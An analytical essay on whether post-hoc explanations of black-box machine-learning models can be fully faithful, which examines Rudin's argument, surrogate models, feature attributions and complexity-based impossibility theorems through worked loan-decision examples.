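# Can Post-hoc Explanations of Black-Box Models Be Fully Faithful?

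## What are black boxes, post-hoc explanations and faithfulness?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to show people why machine-learning models give the outputs they do. Many of its methods take a model that nobody can follow and produce a simpler account of it afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether such an account can ever be completely true to the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it cannot, and that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read directly. The dispute depends on the meaning of a few terms, several of which researchers use loosely.

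A predictive model is a function that takes an input, usually a list of facts about one case, and returns an output. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and record of missed payments and return "approve" or "deny", or a probability that the applicant will default. Researchers write the model as f, the input as x and the prediction as f(x), and they call each entry in x, such as income, a feature. In machine learning, an algorithm finds f instead of a person writing it by hand. The algorithm searches a large family of functions for one that fits the records of past loans, and the result may be three rules or several million numbers.

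### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a predictive model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, from proprietary models, whose owners keep the formula secret even if it is simple. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be secret but not complicated. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it.

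If a complicated model is open to inspection, an outsider who wants to explain it knows which features it uses and the form of its function, can study its parts separately, and can run it on any number of invented applicants. With a secret model, the outsider may have none of this. Rudin points out that they may not even be able to query it, so they may have only the past decisions that the owner or a court has released.

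The remedies also differ. The owner of a short secret formula could explain it completely by publishing it, but publishing the several million numbers inside a neural network would barely help readers understand it. Some models are both complicated and secret. Rudin sees a commercial incentive for owners to complicate their secret models, because rivals could easily reverse-engineer very simple ones.

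### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. According to Rudin, the most common form is a second model that should replicate most of what the black box does. Such a model is usually called a surrogate. To build one for the bank, an analyst feeds the black box a large number of applications, records its decisions, and fits a small decision tree to them. The analyst doesn't use data on whether applicants later repaid, because the tree has to imitate the bank's model, not predict repayment. The resulting rule might be "deny if debts exceed half of yearly income, otherwise approve".

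A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. For one refused applicant, the scores might be +0.6 for debts, +0.3 for missed payments and −0.1 for income, where positive scores push towards refusal. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the explanation method LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* with a medical example in which a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A saliency map does the same for images by highlighting the pixels with high scores. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of scores, unlike a surrogate, does not by itself let the reader work out the output for another input.

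Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The decision tree is a global explanation if the analyst offers it as an account of all applicants. A local explanation covers one prediction or a small region of similar inputs, for example "for applicants much like this one, another thousand dollars of debt raises the estimated risk of default by two points". Ribeiro and colleagues warn against reading a local explanation as a global one. A feature that matters a lot across the population may hardly matter near one case, and vice versa.

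### Matching the outputs and matching the computation

Calling an explanation faithful can mean either of two things. The weaker is output agreement, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same output. If g is the surrogate and f is the bank's model, the analyst counts the applications in the bank's files for which g(x) = f(x) and divides by the total. The result depends on the files as well as on g. A surrogate may do well on salaried applicants but badly on the self-employed, and overall agreement will still be high if the files contain few self-employed applicants.

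The stronger kind is faithfulness to the computation, which means that the explanation names the features and steps the model actually uses. An explanation can be faithful in the weaker sense without being faithful in this one. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who has missed a payment in the past year and uses no other information. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a surrogate that refuses everyone who pays a penalty interest rate on a credit card. In the bank's files, the two features always occur together because the card companies charge the penalty rate after a missed payment.

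| Applicant | Missed a payment | Pays a penalty rate | Bank's model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the files, first group | yes | yes | deny | deny |
| In the files, second group | no | no | approve | approve |
| New applicant | yes | no, the card company waived it | deny | approve |

The surrogate matches the model's output on every file but gives the wrong reason for every refusal. Further testing on the same files would not reveal the mistake. It shows up only when an applicant has one feature without the other, and by then someone may have spent months getting a penalty rate removed because they believed it was the obstacle.

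Rudin's example comes from models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models depend explicitly on age and criminal history, but not explicitly on race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, an explanation could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately using a rule about race that the black box never applies. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved that an explanation can match every output of a model and still mislead people about which features the model uses. They also found that misleading explanations can win the trust of experts in law and criminal justice.

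Feature attributions have the same weakness. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used four features, which did not include body mass index. One established way of computing attributions still attributed part of the model's predictions to body mass index, because it correlates with the features the model uses.

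They then measured how this would affect a borrower, using data from the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub and a model that predicts default. Hypothetical applicants set up to ten of the highest-scoring features, one after another, to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell far more when the method gave scores only to features the model uses than when it spread them over correlated features. Changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect on the output, so an applicant who follows the second kind of explanation wastes some of the effort.

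Chen and colleagues see a use for the second kind. A biologist who wants to know which genes govern the response to a drug is interested in the cells more than in any one fitted model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the scores that spread credit over correlated features recovered more of the causal genes. But these scores describe the data, and it is a mistake to read them as a description of the model. Rudin similarly says that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

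Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as the agreement of an explanation with the mechanisms the model used, while *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines it as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) also ties fidelity to outputs, but reserves "faithfulness" for a test that removes the features identified as important in an explanation, one after another, and measures how the model's output changes. This test measures more than output agreement. In the invented bank, it would reveal the surrogate's error, because deleting the penalty rate from an application leaves the refusal in place. Readers can learn little from a report of "95% fidelity" unless they know which of these the author measured.

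### Explanations that merely convince

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers who study models of text often measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with those human annotators highlighted, or by asking people for their opinion, neither of which involves examining the model.

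Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon place more confidence in the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So a study that finds people make better decisions with explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

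They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes that the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of all or nothing, and to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and given inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness and the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

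### Models that people can read directly

An inherently interpretable model has a form so restricted that people can read its reasoning from the model itself. In Rudin's lending example, the model refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past account, or has at least four bad past accounts, or has a recent delinquency along with a high share of delinquent accounts. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her. That condition is part of the model, so the question of whether the explanation matches the model doesn't arise in the same way as when a second model produces the explanation.

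Rudin does not give a single definition of interpretability, because she thinks it depends on the domain. For a table of meaningful features, such as a credit file, a useful standard is often sparsity, meaning that the model uses few features or rules. Sparsity is not a useful standard for photographs, since a model that used only six pixels would be no easier to understand. For these, she prefers networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as one bird's head with another's.

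She also treats interpretability as a spectrum. Models in which people can see how all the variables jointly relate to each other are at one end. Lightly constrained models are towards the other end, such as one whose only restriction is that estimated risk must rise with debt. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) separate fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones, and prefer the former for most problems with tabular data.

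Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be checked. Their example is attention mechanisms, the components of a neural network that weight some words of a text more than others. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. A rule list with three conditions is hard to misread in this way, but the label "inherently interpretable" is also applied to many other kinds of model.

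### What people want explanations for

One use of post-hoc explanations is to find faults that accuracy figures conceal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out messages right. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have no connection with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Rudin cites a similar fault in medicine, where a neural network reading chest x-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the x-ray equipment. To reveal such faults, an explanation has to correctly identify the features the model uses. An explanation that matched every output but attributed them to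 a relevant, correlated feature would hide the fault.

People affected by a model's decision want explanations so that they can contest it or get a different one next time. A borrower who is refused a loan needs to know whether the bank relied on an error in her file, or what to change before applying again. European data-protection law has prompted talk of a "right to an explanation", though Rudin finds it unclear whether the law requires that explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

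Explanations also matter when deciding whether to rely on a model. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction, which a doctor needs before treating a patient, from trust in a model, which a hospital needs before putting it into service. To help the hospital judge the model, they propose explaining a set of cases chosen to represent the model's behaviour. Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretability lets users decide whether to trust a model, and that users who can see how it works may well decide not to. They therefore object to the common assumption that interpretability produces trust.

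## What is the argument, and does it go through?

Rudin first made the argument in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2018 workshop paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. She published the finished article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019 as *Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*.

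The central passage is one short paragraph. It opens with "Explanations must be wrong" and gives a reason. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it "would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original any more. In brackets, Rudin adds that the original model would in that case be interpretable. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

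1. An explanation is a separate, readable model that should reproduce the behaviour of a black box.
2. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
3. If it equalled the black box, nobody would need the black box, which would have been interpretable all along.
4. A black box is not interpretable.
5. So no explanation of a black box is completely faithful, and each one is wrong somewhere.
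6. If an explanation is wrong on some inputs and nobody can tell which, people cannot trust it, and so they cannot trust the black box either.
7. So high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read.

Rudin is inconsistent about how strong the fifth step is. She first says what "must" be the case, but a few lines later she warns only that an explanation "can be" inaccurate for some inputs. Her critics discuss the stronger claim, which is the one worth testing.

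A small loan model is enough to test the argument. It has three yes-or-no inputs, which record whether the applicant has a short credit history (A), has defaulted in the past (B), and has missed a payment recently (C). The model denies the loan if (A and B) or C. An analyst proposes a simpler surrogate, "deny if C". There are only eight possible kinds of applicant, so a table can list them all.

| A: short history | B: past default | C: recent missed payment | Model | Surrogate |
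|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | approve | approve |
| no | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | **deny** | **approve** |
| no | no | yes | deny | deny |
| yes | no | yes | deny | deny |
| no | yes | yes | deny | deny |
| yes | yes | yes | deny | deny |

The surrogate agrees with the model on seven of the eight inputs and is wrong on the other one, as Rudin's conclusion predicts. The share of applicants it gets wrong depends on how many have that input, which is a short history, a past default and no recent missed payment. If 2% of the bank's applicants have it, output agreement is 98%, but at a branch where 30% do, agreement is 70%.

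### A replica, or any true statement?

The statement "C alone is enough for denial" is as short as the surrogate. The last four rows of the table support it, and no row contradicts it.

Read as a complete model, "Deny if C" implies that the bank refuses everyone with a recent missed payment and approves everyone without one. Only the part about approvals is false, and dropping it leaves a true statement. So the surrogate is wrong because one condition is applied to every applicant, not because it is short.

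A partial statement can still give a lot of information. Each of the eight kinds of applicant can get either answer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models with these three features. An applicant with a recent missed payment who learns only that the bank refused her can rule out half of them. If she also learns that C alone is enough, she knows the answer in four rows of the table, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible models. The surrogate narrows the 256 down to a single model, but it is the wrong one. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), researchers working on post-hoc methods generally expect explanations to give information about the function beyond the prediction, though they rarely discuss this openly. "C alone is enough" gives such information, even though it doesn't replicate the model.

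Rudin could reply that by "explanation" she means a model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour, so a sentence that leaves out half the applicants doesn't qualify. But she illustrates her definition with the statement that, according to the black box, borrowers who are behind on their existing debts default more often on new ones. That statement describes a tendency, and nobody could use it to work out the model's answer for a particular person. She also proposes that researchers call approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". In the loan example, the analyst could then correct the surrogate's error by replacing it with a weaker claim that is true: "The model refuses everyone with a recent missed payment and approves most kinds of applicant without one."

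Some accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science do not require a replica either. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) uses one from James Woodward, on which an explanation identifies features that are sufficient for the outcome at certain values and would change it at certain others. For an applicant whose only problem is a recent missed payment, C meets both conditions.

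Many defenders of post-hoc explanations don't use this reply. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, quote Rudin's sentence about equality and argue that explanations can help doctors even if they don't replicate the model's reasoning. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, and *SIDEs* (2024) defend explanations that misrepresent the model, comparing them to the deliberate simplifications of the natural sciences. All three concede more than the loan example requires, since some short statements about a model are simply true.

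An explanation can be true and still be inadequate. "The model looks at C" is true of every applicant in the table, but a refused applicant learns almost nothing from it. Rudin makes this complaint about saliency maps. She shows a picture for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so neither helps anyone understand why the network would choose one label over the other. An incomplete statement can also mislead. Suppose an applicant has all three problems and the bank tells her, correctly, that her missed payment was enough for denial. She pays on time for a year, applies again, and the bank refuses her because of A and B. These faults are serious, but they come from what the explanations leave out, and the argument that explanations must be *wrong* doesn't establish them.

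### The same function, or the same text?

The claim that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model is also ambiguous, because two programs can compute the same function without sharing any code.

Suppose that instead of writing down the rule "(A and B) or C", the bank used software that gives an applicant 0.37 points for A, 0.41 for B and 0.93 for C, and denies the loan if the total exceeds 0.6. A and B together make 0.78, which is over the limit, and C is over the limit alone, but neither A nor B is. The software therefore gives the same answer as the rule for all eight combinations of A, B and C. An analyst who works out the rule from the outside has produced a post-hoc explanation that is easier to read than the software and right about every applicant. The explanation is the same function as the model, written as a different text.

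This has been done with real models. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction, and the whole collection is usually unreadable even if each tree is readable. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives an algorithm that turns a random forest into the smallest possible single decision tree with exactly the same decision function, and proves that the two match. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) explains that such a tree has to reproduce the forest's decisions over the whole space of possible inputs, not only on the available samples. So a separate procedure can take a trained black box and return a different model whose outputs always agree with it. If "faithful" means output agreement, the general claim that "explanations must be wrong" is false.

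The exact tree may not be much use to a reader, however. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* reports that these trees contain many regions that only copy the forest's behaviour and don't help to classify samples well. An analyst can prune these regions, but the tree then no longer matches the forest everywhere. The smallest exact tree can also be enormous even when the function is simple. For example, the rule "deny if at least 10 of these 20 warning signs are present" fits in one sentence, but a decision tree that tests one sign at a time can't stop until it has found either ten signs present or eleven absent. The smallest tree that computes this rule has 352,716 endpoints. Whether a model has a readable equivalent therefore depends on the language used to express it.

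Faithfulness to the computation is harder to achieve. Fleisher separates two complaints about post-hoc explanations: they sometimes give different predictions from the model, and they compute a very different algorithm. The rule "(A and B) or C" is open only to the second complaint, since the bank's software adds up points and never checks whether A and B are both present. The analyst would be wrong to claim that it did. A complete account of the steps would have to include the weights and the threshold, and would then just restate the software. Rudin's second premise is most plausible here. Still, the analyst can describe the computation accurately in less detail, without giving a single weight, by saying "the software adds up points for three features and denies the loan above a limit."

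### Was the model interpretable all along?

Rudin anticipates the case of an exact surrogate in her bracketed remark. If a readable rule computes the same function as the supposed black box, then on her view that model was already interpretable, so it is not a counterexample.

This reply can make her claim true by definition. She describes the complicated kind of black box as a *function* too complicated for any human to comprehend. If that is what "black box" means, no readable text can compute a black box's function, because anyone who understood the text would comprehend the function. The claim that no black box has a completely faithful, readable explanation then follows from the meaning of the words. The term also becomes hard to apply, because nobody can tell that a random forest is a black box just by looking at its hundreds of trees. Someone would first have to show that the forest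 has no readable equivalent.

But Rudin describes interpretable models as usually constrained in *form*. By that test, the random forest is not interpretable even if a small tree matches it, and neither is the bank's software if its three weights are buried in a thousand lines of code. Her claim that explanations must be wrong is now substantive, but exact surrogates refute it. She needs to define interpretability by a model's function to show that explanations must be wrong, and by its form to tell developers what to build. *No silver bullet*, which is about the need to explain even supposedly interpretable models, points out that no rigorous definition of an interpretable model exists and says researchers are unlikely to agree on one.

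A limit on the size of explanations would remove the circularity. Each of A, B and C makes a difference for some applicant, so if an explanation of the whole loan model can mention only one feature, it must be wrong for at least one applicant, as anyone can check in the table. With a limit of three features, an exact explanation exists. The claim is then mathematical, and it can be proved or refuted for each function and limit.

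Some of Rudin's reasoning holds under any definition. If the analyst's surrogate is readable and matches the model everywhere, the bank can use the surrogate instead of the model. If it doesn't match everywhere, it gets the model's output wrong for at least one person. This is a good argument against keeping a black box alongside a surrogate that supposedly explains all of it. It doesn't apply to an explanation like "C alone is enough", which could not replace the model and isn't meant to.

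The argument also doesn't apply to models that are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret. If the loan rule were a trade secret, an outsider who could submit eight invented applications would recover it exactly, and the explanation would be short, complete and correct. With thirty yes-or-no features, she would need more than a billion applications to cover every case, and some owners won't let her submit any. These limits on her access don't affect whether a faithful explanation is possible.

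### The untrustworthy tenth

Rudin then argues that explanations that are sometimes wrong cannot be trusted. Her example is a surrogate with 90% agreement. Because it misdescribes the black box in one case out of ten, she concludes that people can't rely on its explanations or, as a result, on the black box itself. This argument depends on nobody knowing which tenth is wrong.

Someone can often tell when a surrogate has failed in a particular case. Before the bank sends an applicant an explanation, it has the model's decision and can run the surrogate on the same application. If the two outputs differ, the surrogate has failed for this person and the bank can withhold the explanation. In the loan example, this happens with the applicant who has a short history, a past default and no recent missed payment. The errors also follow a pattern, because the model outputs "deny" whenever the surrogate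 does. A bank that knew this could rely on the surrogate for every applicant with a recent missed payment and look for another reason for everyone else it refuses.

Errors are harder to find when the model and surrogate give the same output. Both refuse the applicant with all three problems, so she counts towards the seven agreements. But the surrogate implies that she would get the loan if she had no recent missed payment, when in fact the model would still refuse her. To discover this, the bank has to run the model on an altered version of her application. Judging the surrogate by the 90% figure therefore makes the disagreements seem worse than they are, since the bank can spot each one, and misses the bad explanations behind some of the agreements.

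A surrogate can also match the black box's outputs while relying on different features from the black box. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, recommends testing for this separately by computing feature attributions for both models on the same inputs and measuring how much the lists of top features overlap. But this test is only as reliable as the attributions, which are themselves post-hoc explanations.

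Rudin's worry is well founded for people who cannot run any of these checks. A refused applicant who gets a letter from the bank cannot query the model or the surrogate, and if 100 of the bank's 1,000 letters are wrong, she cannot tell whether hers is one of them. An engineer looking for faults is in a much better position, because she can treat the surrogate's output as a lead and test it on the model. It is harder for both of them because, as Watson complains, the vast majority of explanation methods do not even quantify their expected error rates, so users may not know whether a tenth or a third of the explanations are untrustworthy, let alone which ones.

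The argument's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, is weak. The bank can compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later repaid, and a bad surrogate doesn't change that record. A good record is not always enough, because models can fail in new settings, as Watson also notes. If the bank was relying on the explanation to show that the model would work in a new setting, an unreliable explanation leaves it without that assurance, but doesn't give it a reason to think the model is bad. Rudin also asks to know "for certain" that an explanation is correct, a standard that hardly any measuring instrument or medical test would meet.

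### Short reasons from long rule sets

The best evidence against the broad version of Rudin's claim is in an appendix to her article. She returns there to the lending model that refuses an applicant who meets all the conditions in any one of several short lists, called clauses. The loan rule in the table has this form, with "A and B" as one clause and C as the other. Rudin points out that such a model could have hundreds of clauses and fill several pages, but the bank would still need to show a refused client only one. If a clause consists of a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts, and a client has both, they are a "defining reason" for the denial regardless of anything else in her credit history.

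She is careful to assume that the bank has to justify denials but not approvals. The model denies an applicant if any clause applies, so it approves only those for whom every clause fails. If the model had 300 clauses with no features in common, a complete reason for one approval would have to list at least 300 facts about the applicant. Her other example, a falling rule list that predicts whether patients will die, is similarly lopsided. It could put someone in a high-risk group after checking a few conditions, but would have to check several more to sort the patients at low risk.

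The appendix concedes that an explanation can be exact and far shorter than the model. The client's two conditions are completely faithful to what the model did in her case, even though they do not equal the model and she couldn't use them to work out what the bank will tell her neighbour. So the inference from "completely faithful" to "equal to the model" fails for explanations of single decisions. Rudin's short reasons also have the same gap as "C alone is enough", because if several of the hundreds of clauses apply to a client and the bank shows her only one, she can fix that problem and still be refused.

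Rudin does not concede that post-hoc methods deliver reasons of this quality. The bank copies the client's reason out of the model, so the reason is known to be true. A neural network has no clause to copy, so someone has to find a sufficient condition and prove that it holds. But whether it holds depends only on the function, not on how the bank has written the function down. "C alone is enough" is also true of the software that adds up points, although no line of its code states it. An analyst can confirm it by running the software on the four kinds of applicant with a recent missed payment. With thirty yes-or-no features, the same check would cover 2²⁹ kinds of applicant, which is over 500 million. The point-adding software allows a shortcut, because C's 0.93 points already exceed the limit of 0.6 and no other feature takes points away. In a deep neural network, the effect of one feature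 can depend on the values of all the others, so no single weight can show whether the condition holds.

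## What can be proved about the errors of a simpler explanation?

Rudin's claim becomes a theorem once "simpler" has an exact meaning. One candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. It depends only on what the function does, not on how it is written. The bank's point-adding software and the rule "(A and B) or C" have the same Kolmogorov complexity, even if the software is a thousand lines long, because they give the same answer for every applicant. "Deny if at least 10 of these 20 warning signs are present" also has low complexity because a one-line program can count the signs, even though its smallest exact decision tree is enormous.

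Switching from one programming language to another changes K(f) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. A more serious difficulty is that K(f) is uncomputable. The length of any program for f is an upper bound on K(f), but no general procedure can establish that there isn't a shorter program.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove a "complexity gap theorem". If an explanation g has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model f, then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one input x. The proof is short:

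1. Suppose g gives the same output as f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g, which is K(g) bits long, also computes f.
3. So K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

Rao's own statement requires the gap to exceed a constant that depends on the machine, but the proof works without it.

This claim is nearly Rudin's sentence in symbols, since its proof starts from the same equality between explanation and model. But "simpler" no longer depends on what people can comprehend, so the claim isn't true by definition in the way her version risked being. It is also consistent with the exact surrogates that were counterexamples to the broad version. A random forest and the single tree that reproduces it are the same function, so neither is simpler than the other in this sense. An exact explanation can be much shorter than the model's code, but not shorter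 than the shortest program for the same function.

Rao defines an explanation as a function that gives an output for every input. "C alone is enough for denial" isn't such a function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to feature attributions, which have their own impossibility results, or to guaranteed reasons for single predictions, where the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them.

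Even for surrogates, nobody can use the theorem to prove that a particular explanation has errors. That would require knowing that the black box has no program as short as the explanation, and there is no general way to find that out.

### One wrong input, or many?

The gap theorem guarantees that a simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input. Rao tries to give the size of that error with an "error-complexity trade-off". If the explanation g is simpler than the model f, g's largest error over all inputs is at least the smallest distance between an output of f and some other possible output. For a model that answers "approve" or "deny", with each disagreement counting as an error of 1, the bound is 1, which means only that the explanation is wrong about someone, as the gap theorem already showed. For a model that returns a probability, the bound is zero, because there are other probabilities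 arbitrarily close to any output.

The bound doesn't grow with the complexity of the model in either case. Rao assumes that it does when he argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. His theorems support the weaker conclusion that a readable surrogate for a sufficiently complex model must have some error on at least one input.

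He also claims that the average error must be above zero, but this is false if the inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree never occur. If nobody at a branch has the one combination that "deny if C" gets wrong, that surrogate's average error there is zero, although it is simpler than the model. Some inputs can't occur anywhere, such as an applicant who has never had a bank account and is overdrawn, so an error on them harms nobody.

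For most functions, though, short explanations are wrong far more often. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A model can answer yes or no for each one, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible models. If each explanation is a program of at most 1,000 bits, there are only 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 possible explanations (one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on). Even if each program computed a different function, fewer than one model in 2¹⁰⁴⁷⁵⁷⁵ would have an exact explanation that short.

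Approximate explanations of this length hardly do better. Suppose someone makes a model by tossing a coin for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. Any given explanation will agree with it on about half of them. Rao uses a standard inequality about coin tosses to calculate that the chance of agreement on three quarters or more is at most e raised to the power −131,072. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ (about e⁶⁹⁴) explanations to try, so it is practically certain that none of them reaches three quarters. The same calculation with a lower threshold shows that almost certainly none reaches even 52%. Rao states his result for explanations nearly as long as the complete list of answers, but the proof only works up to about 18% of that length, or some 189,000 bits here. That is still far longer than anything one would call a simple explanation.

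### Why trained models are different

These numbers describe random functions, and trained models are not random functions. Nobody can learn a random function from examples, because its answers in the training data carry no information about its answers for other inputs. A model that predicts well for new applicants must have learned some regularity.

The training process also directly limits how complex a model can be. Anyone who has the training data, the learning program and the random seed can reproduce the model exactly, so together these are a complete description of it. Suppose a bank trains a model on 5,000 past loans, recording twenty yes-or-no features for each and whether the borrower repaid. That is 105,000 bits of data. If the learning program takes another 105,000 bits, the full description is about a fifth as long as the list of 1,048,576 answers that a typical random function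 needs. It is still 210 times as long as a 1,000-bit explanation, so this doesn't prove that the bank's model has a readable equivalent. But only a tiny minority of functions have a description this short, so an argument about most functions doesn't rule out a readable equivalent for this model.

### More features, smaller neighbourhoods

Many models return a number, such as a risk of default. Rao considers models that are Lipschitz, meaning the output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. He scales each of the d features to run from 0 to 1, divides the input space into equal boxes, and uses an explanation that gives one number per box. To keep the error below δ, he needs at least L√d/(2δ) divisions along each feature. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, one feature requires 5 boxes, two require 64, and ten require about 1.1 trillion, because each of the ten needs 16 divisions.

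This exponential growth is only an upper bound, because there may be a shorter way to write the explanation. For example, the average of ten features is a Lipschitz function, and one line of code computes it exactly. Rao also offers a lower bound on the explanation's length and takes it to confirm that the exponential growth is unavoidable. But this lower bound grows only roughly in proportion to the number of features. It also can't hold for every Lipschitz function, since a model that always returns zero is Lipschitz and has a very short exact explanation.

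The counting argument supports his conclusion better. Dividing the range of each of the ten features into four makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 boxes. A function can have either a small peak or a small dip of 0.125 in the middle of each box, and a reader could work out which boxes have peaks from an explanation accurate to within 0.1. So there are as many of these functions to tell apart as there were yes-or-no models with twenty features, and almost all of them need an explanation about a million bits long. Some smooth functions of ten features therefore have no short, accurate explanation, but the argument doesn't show whether any useful trained model is among them.

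The number of features can also overstate the difficulty. Rao shows that if the data have 1,000 features but lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the boxes need to cover only that surface, and the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. But the explanation may then be wrong about inputs unlike those in the data. The surrogate that gave a penalty interest rate as the reason had this fault.

Any global explanation can also serve as a local one, so the best local explanation of a given length is at least as accurate as the best global one. A local explanation can also be much shorter for the same accuracy. Suppose again that L = 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, and that the model gives an applicant a 0.3 risk of default. Then everyone within a distance of 0.1 from her has a predicted risk between 0.2 and 0.4, so "about 0.3" is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood, however many features there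 are.

Rao's proof covers only neighbourhoods of radius δ/L or less. He claims that explanations stay almost as short for larger neighbourhoods, but his argument leaves out the length added by storing a separate value for each part of them. He also thinks the result justifies local methods such as LIME, but those methods are supposed to tell people which features matter, and an explanation such as "about 0.3" doesn't identify any.

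### A four-way impossibility

None of these theorems takes into account whether the model is any good. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add performance to the picture. They argue that four things can't go together: a complex environment, a model that performs well in it, an explanation people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. Their models can be random, as language models are. For an input x, the model gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x). Apart from a small logarithmic term and a constant, their inequality is:

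average of −log₂ Q(y|x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(y|x)

The first term is the expected log perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct outputs lower probabilities. A correct output with a probability of 1/8 contributes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 contributes nothing. The second term is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation for the input x. Suzuki and Wang define this as a text from which a computer could calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. This is the strictest form of output agreement, though they point out that the inequality also covers the model's internal states if those are counted as part of the output. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and its average measures how complex the environment is.

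The proof treats the explanation as the first part of a compressed file. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the model's probabilities and use them to build a code in which the output y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation followed by the code for y is then a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is a patternless string of 1,000 bits. If a completely faithful explanation of the model takes 300 bits, the model can't give the correct answer a probability much above 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. A model that has memorised the string can give it a probability close to 1, but a completely faithful explanation of that model has to contain the string.

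However, some of the complexity on the right-hand side may be pure randomness, which doesn't require a longer explanation. Suppose the outputs are sequences of 1,000 fair coin tosses. Their average complexity is about 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its log perplexity is also 1,000 bits, and the inequality holds however short the explanation is. The explanation "all sequences are equally likely" is short, easy to understand and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang's theorem still holds in this example only because a log perplexity of 1,000 bits counts as poor performance, even though no model could do better.

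Likewise, in any environment, no model's log perplexity can be lower than the entropy of the outputs, which is the average randomness left once the input is known. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that this part of the bound has no implications for the length of explanations. They prove that the rest of the bound can be arbitrarily large, using an environment that always produces the same patternless string and so has zero entropy.

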